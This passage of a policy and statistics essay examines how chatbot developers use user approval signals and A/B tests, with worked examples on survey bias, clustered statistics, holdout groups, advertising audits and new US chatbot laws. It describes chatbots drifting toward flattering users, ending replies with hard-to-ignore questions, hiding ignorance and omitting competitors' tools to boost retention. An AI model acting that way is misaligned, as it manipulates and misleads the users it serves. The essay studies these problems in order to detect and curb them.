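**Expert judgement.** Experts can compare the old and new versions' replies to a sample of live prompts without knowing which version wrote each reply. If users' approval has risen but the experts prefer the old version, the new one has failed. OpenAI's testers gave a warning of this kind before the GPT-4o update, but the company let users' approval outweigh it. Setting this rule beforehand would have made the warning harder to override.

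**Delayed surveys.** Two weeks after a conversation, the developer can ask a random sample of users whether the answer turned out to be good. If answers that got a thumbs-up do no better in the survey than the rest, the thumbs-up is a poor signal. The developer also has to watch who responds. Suppose it surveys 1,000 users of the old version of the model and 1,000 users of the new one. For the old version, 300 respond and 70% of them are satisfied. For the new one, 200 respond and 80% are satisfied. The percentage is higher, but the number of people known to be satisfied has fallen from 210 to 160, perhaps because unhappy users have left.

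The developer keeps a random 1% of users on the old model for six months or more as a long-term comparison group. The update has failed if these users are doing as well as those on the new model, or if users on the new model use the chatbot more but report less benefit.

Short tests tend to exaggerate progress when a company releases only the updates that do well in them. Suppose a company tests updates that have no effect, and chance moves each measured result by about one percentage point in either direction. The updates with positive results will show an average gain of about 0.8 points. After releasing ten of them, the company will believe it has gained about 8 points, but the comparison group will show no difference.

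Nie and colleagues report lifts in engagement breadth for their eight public versions that would add up to about 21% if all of them lasted. Each lift comes from a one-week comparison with the previous version, so confirming the total would have required keeping a group on V7 throughout. They acknowledge that model updates do not fully explain the growth they saw over the period.

Users in a comparison group miss real improvements. They should at least receive safety fixes, and the developer should end the experiment early if the old model proves harmful.

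### How much a million prompts can show

Han and colleagues randomised users in their live test, but calculated the statistics as if every prompt were an independent trial. With $N$ prompts per version, and rates of hearts $p_t$ for the new version, $p_c$ for the old one and $\bar p$ for their average, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_t - p_c}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/N}}$$

A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the smaller weight on hearts, $N$ is 1,000,000 and the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.1097%, which gives a $z$ of about 2.1.

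The prompts are not independent, because the same person may send dozens of them, and some people tap hearts much more readily than others. Suppose everyone who taps hearts leaves exactly two. The 1,000 hearts in the baseline group then come from 500 people, and adding or removing one person changes the count by two. The variance of the count is $500 \times 2^2 = 2{,}000$ instead of 1,000, and $z$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

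| | Smaller weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (baseline 1,000) | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| $z$ if prompts are independent | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 95% range for the lift | +0.7% to +19% | +19% to +37% |
| $z$ if the variance is doubled | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 95% range for the lift | −3% to +22% | +15% to +41% |

A few enthusiasts can cause this. If 900 people leave one heart each and ten people leave ten each, the variance is $900 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}900$, almost double the 1,000 it would be if 1,000 people left one heart each. The smaller lift would stop being significant if the variance rose by only 17%, whereas the larger one would still be significant after an eightfold increase. Han and colleagues do not report how many users were in each group or how the hearts were spread among them, so the true variance is unknown. This matters because the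 smaller lift, the one in doubt, came from the version with the smaller weight, which they considered a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness.

The remedy is to compare users instead of prompts, as Nie and colleagues do for engagement breadth.

When hearts are rare, a test's precision depends on the number of hearts, not the number of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5% lift, a test needs about 6.3 million independent prompts per version if 0.1% of replies get a heart, but only about 56,000 if 10% do. At the 0.1% rate, a test with a million prompts per version would miss a real 5% fall in hearts about four times out of five, so a finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out harm.

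### A/B tests as a selection pressure

Choosing releases by A/B test can select for retention even if the developer never trains on engagement. One candidate may give more accurate answers, while another ends each reply with a question that is hard to ignore. Both changes can raise retention, and a retention test doesn't measure why it rose, so the developer releases both and builds the next version on them.

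To see how this could add up, suppose each candidate is equally likely to be a little more or less clingy than its predecessor, and a little more or less accurate, and that both qualities affect retention equally. The developer releases candidates that are higher on both, rejects those that are lower on both, and releases half of the rest. Three quarters of the released versions will be clingier than the ones they replace. After 50 releases, about 25 more will have increased clinginess than reduced it. If coin flips decided the releases, the difference would typically be about seven, in either direction.

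Real drift would probably be slower, because A/B tests are noisy, most changes have little to do with clinginess, and companies also reject candidates for other reasons. But selection can happen without a live test. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any new model whose predicted rate of hearts is too low, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A developer who followed this advice would favour replies that get hearts even if training gave hearts no weight.

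A developer could test for this effect by keeping the versions it rejects and having reviewers compare them with the ones it releases, without knowing which are which. The reviewers would measure how often each version flatters users, adds needless questions, avoids admitting ignorance, or fails to mention a competitor's free tool. If the released versions do these things more often than the rejected ones but are no more helpful, the A/B tests are selecting for retention in ways that are bad for users.

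An experiment would provide stronger evidence. The developer could choose releases by retention for one group of users and by expert judgement for another, using the same training methods for both, and compare the models after a dozen releases. The models could also differ by chance, so the experiment would need several groups of each kind, which would be expensive. The published accounts of live training at Chai, Meta and Cursor include neither comparison.

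### Accredited audits in advertising

Advertisers pay according to counts of views and clicks, so they want an outside party to check those counts. The Media Rating Council's standard distinguishes two kinds of invalid traffic. Companies can find general invalid traffic with lists and routine checks, because it comes from known data centres or from crawlers that identify themselves. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis or human investigation to find. It includes hijacked devices, bots that pose as people, and click farms, where real people click on instruction.

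Every accredited company must filter out general invalid traffic. Filtering sophisticated invalid traffic is optional for many measures but required for some, such as digital audience figures. Companies must also reassess their risks at least once a year, keep evidence for each filtering rule, disclose how much traffic they removed, and give legitimate publishers a way to challenge a finding. The Media Rating Council (2024) has since added requirements, including some on privacy and connected televisions.

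Independent accountants audit the companies every year. They inspect code, test controls and run activity they designed through live systems, which is a kind of seeded test. The details are confidential, so the public learns mainly which measures have passed. For example, the Media Rating Council (2026) lists DoubleVerify's measures of attention to ads as accredited with both kinds of filtering.

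AI developers could adopt most of these audit practices to detect hearts from crawlers and fake accounts. They would still miss sincere approval of bad advice, because the audits only check whether activity is legitimate. How audits should treat AI agents is also unsettled. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) describes activity by agents with a human involved as a grey area. The council expects to complete new AI standards in phases, ending in early 2027.

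### Rules on fake engagement and chatbot design

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, prohibits buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots. The ban applies only if the buyer knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the indicators misrepresent the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose. The FTC (2025) restated the ban in a template for warning letters. According to the law firm BCLP, the agency decided not to cover metrics that bring an algorithmic advantage but aren't visible to the public. Fake hearts visible only to a chatbot's developer would probably fall outside the ban, although other fraud laws might apply.

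California and New York have gone further on chatbot design, but mainly to protect children. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most duties start on 1 July. Operators that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or suggesting the child needs to return often. The default limits on use are one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must also get an independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, then another every two years, and publish a high-level summary of each.

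The new law replaces the provisions on minors in an earlier law, which has applied since January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). A separate California law bars social media platforms from offering infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feeds to users under 16 (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*).

New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers many chatbots not marketed as companions, as Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains. Covered chatbots may not flatter minors, act sycophantically toward them, or drive engagement in ways that override the chatbots' safety guardrails. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) notes that the law does not define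 flattery or sycophancy. Penalties include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

These laws regulate what a chatbot does more than how its developer trains it. A reward for return visits might be lawful in New York if the guardrails work, but the developer could still be liable for flattery that the reward happened to produce. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* reports that Chinese rules call for preventing overdependence on human-like AI, while the EU's AI Act addresses emotions mainly by regulating systems that recognise them.

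### What outsiders still cannot see

Researchers can audit some of a platform's behaviour without its help. Milli and colleagues used ordinary users' accounts to compare Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds. Anyone can also give a chatbot the same prompts every month and count the flattering replies.

Harm that builds up over months is harder to study. Help Net Security cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes. The analysis found sycophancy in over 70% of the messages, but without a comparison with other users, the result can't show whether sycophancy contributed to the outcomes. Safety checks that examine one reply at a time will miss a long series of replies that are each only mildly harmful.

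Outside tests can show that a chatbot has become more flattering, but not why. The developer may have given thumbs-ups more weight, changed the system prompt, or released whichever version did best in an A/B test. Even Han and colleagues, whose paper is unusually detailed, redact the figures behind the correlation they report between predicted and actual hearts. Outsiders usually can't learn how much feedback a developer filtered out, how many accounts the remaining feedback came from, which metrics the developer used to decide on a release, or whether any users stayed on the old model for comparison.

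Lawsuits may make some of this public. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press. Accredited auditors could more routinely inspect the records in confidence and publish only whether the developer had passed each test. Advertisers can press for such audits because they pay for the traffic. Individual chatbot users have much less bargaining power, so the pressure would probably have to come from regulators or large business customers.
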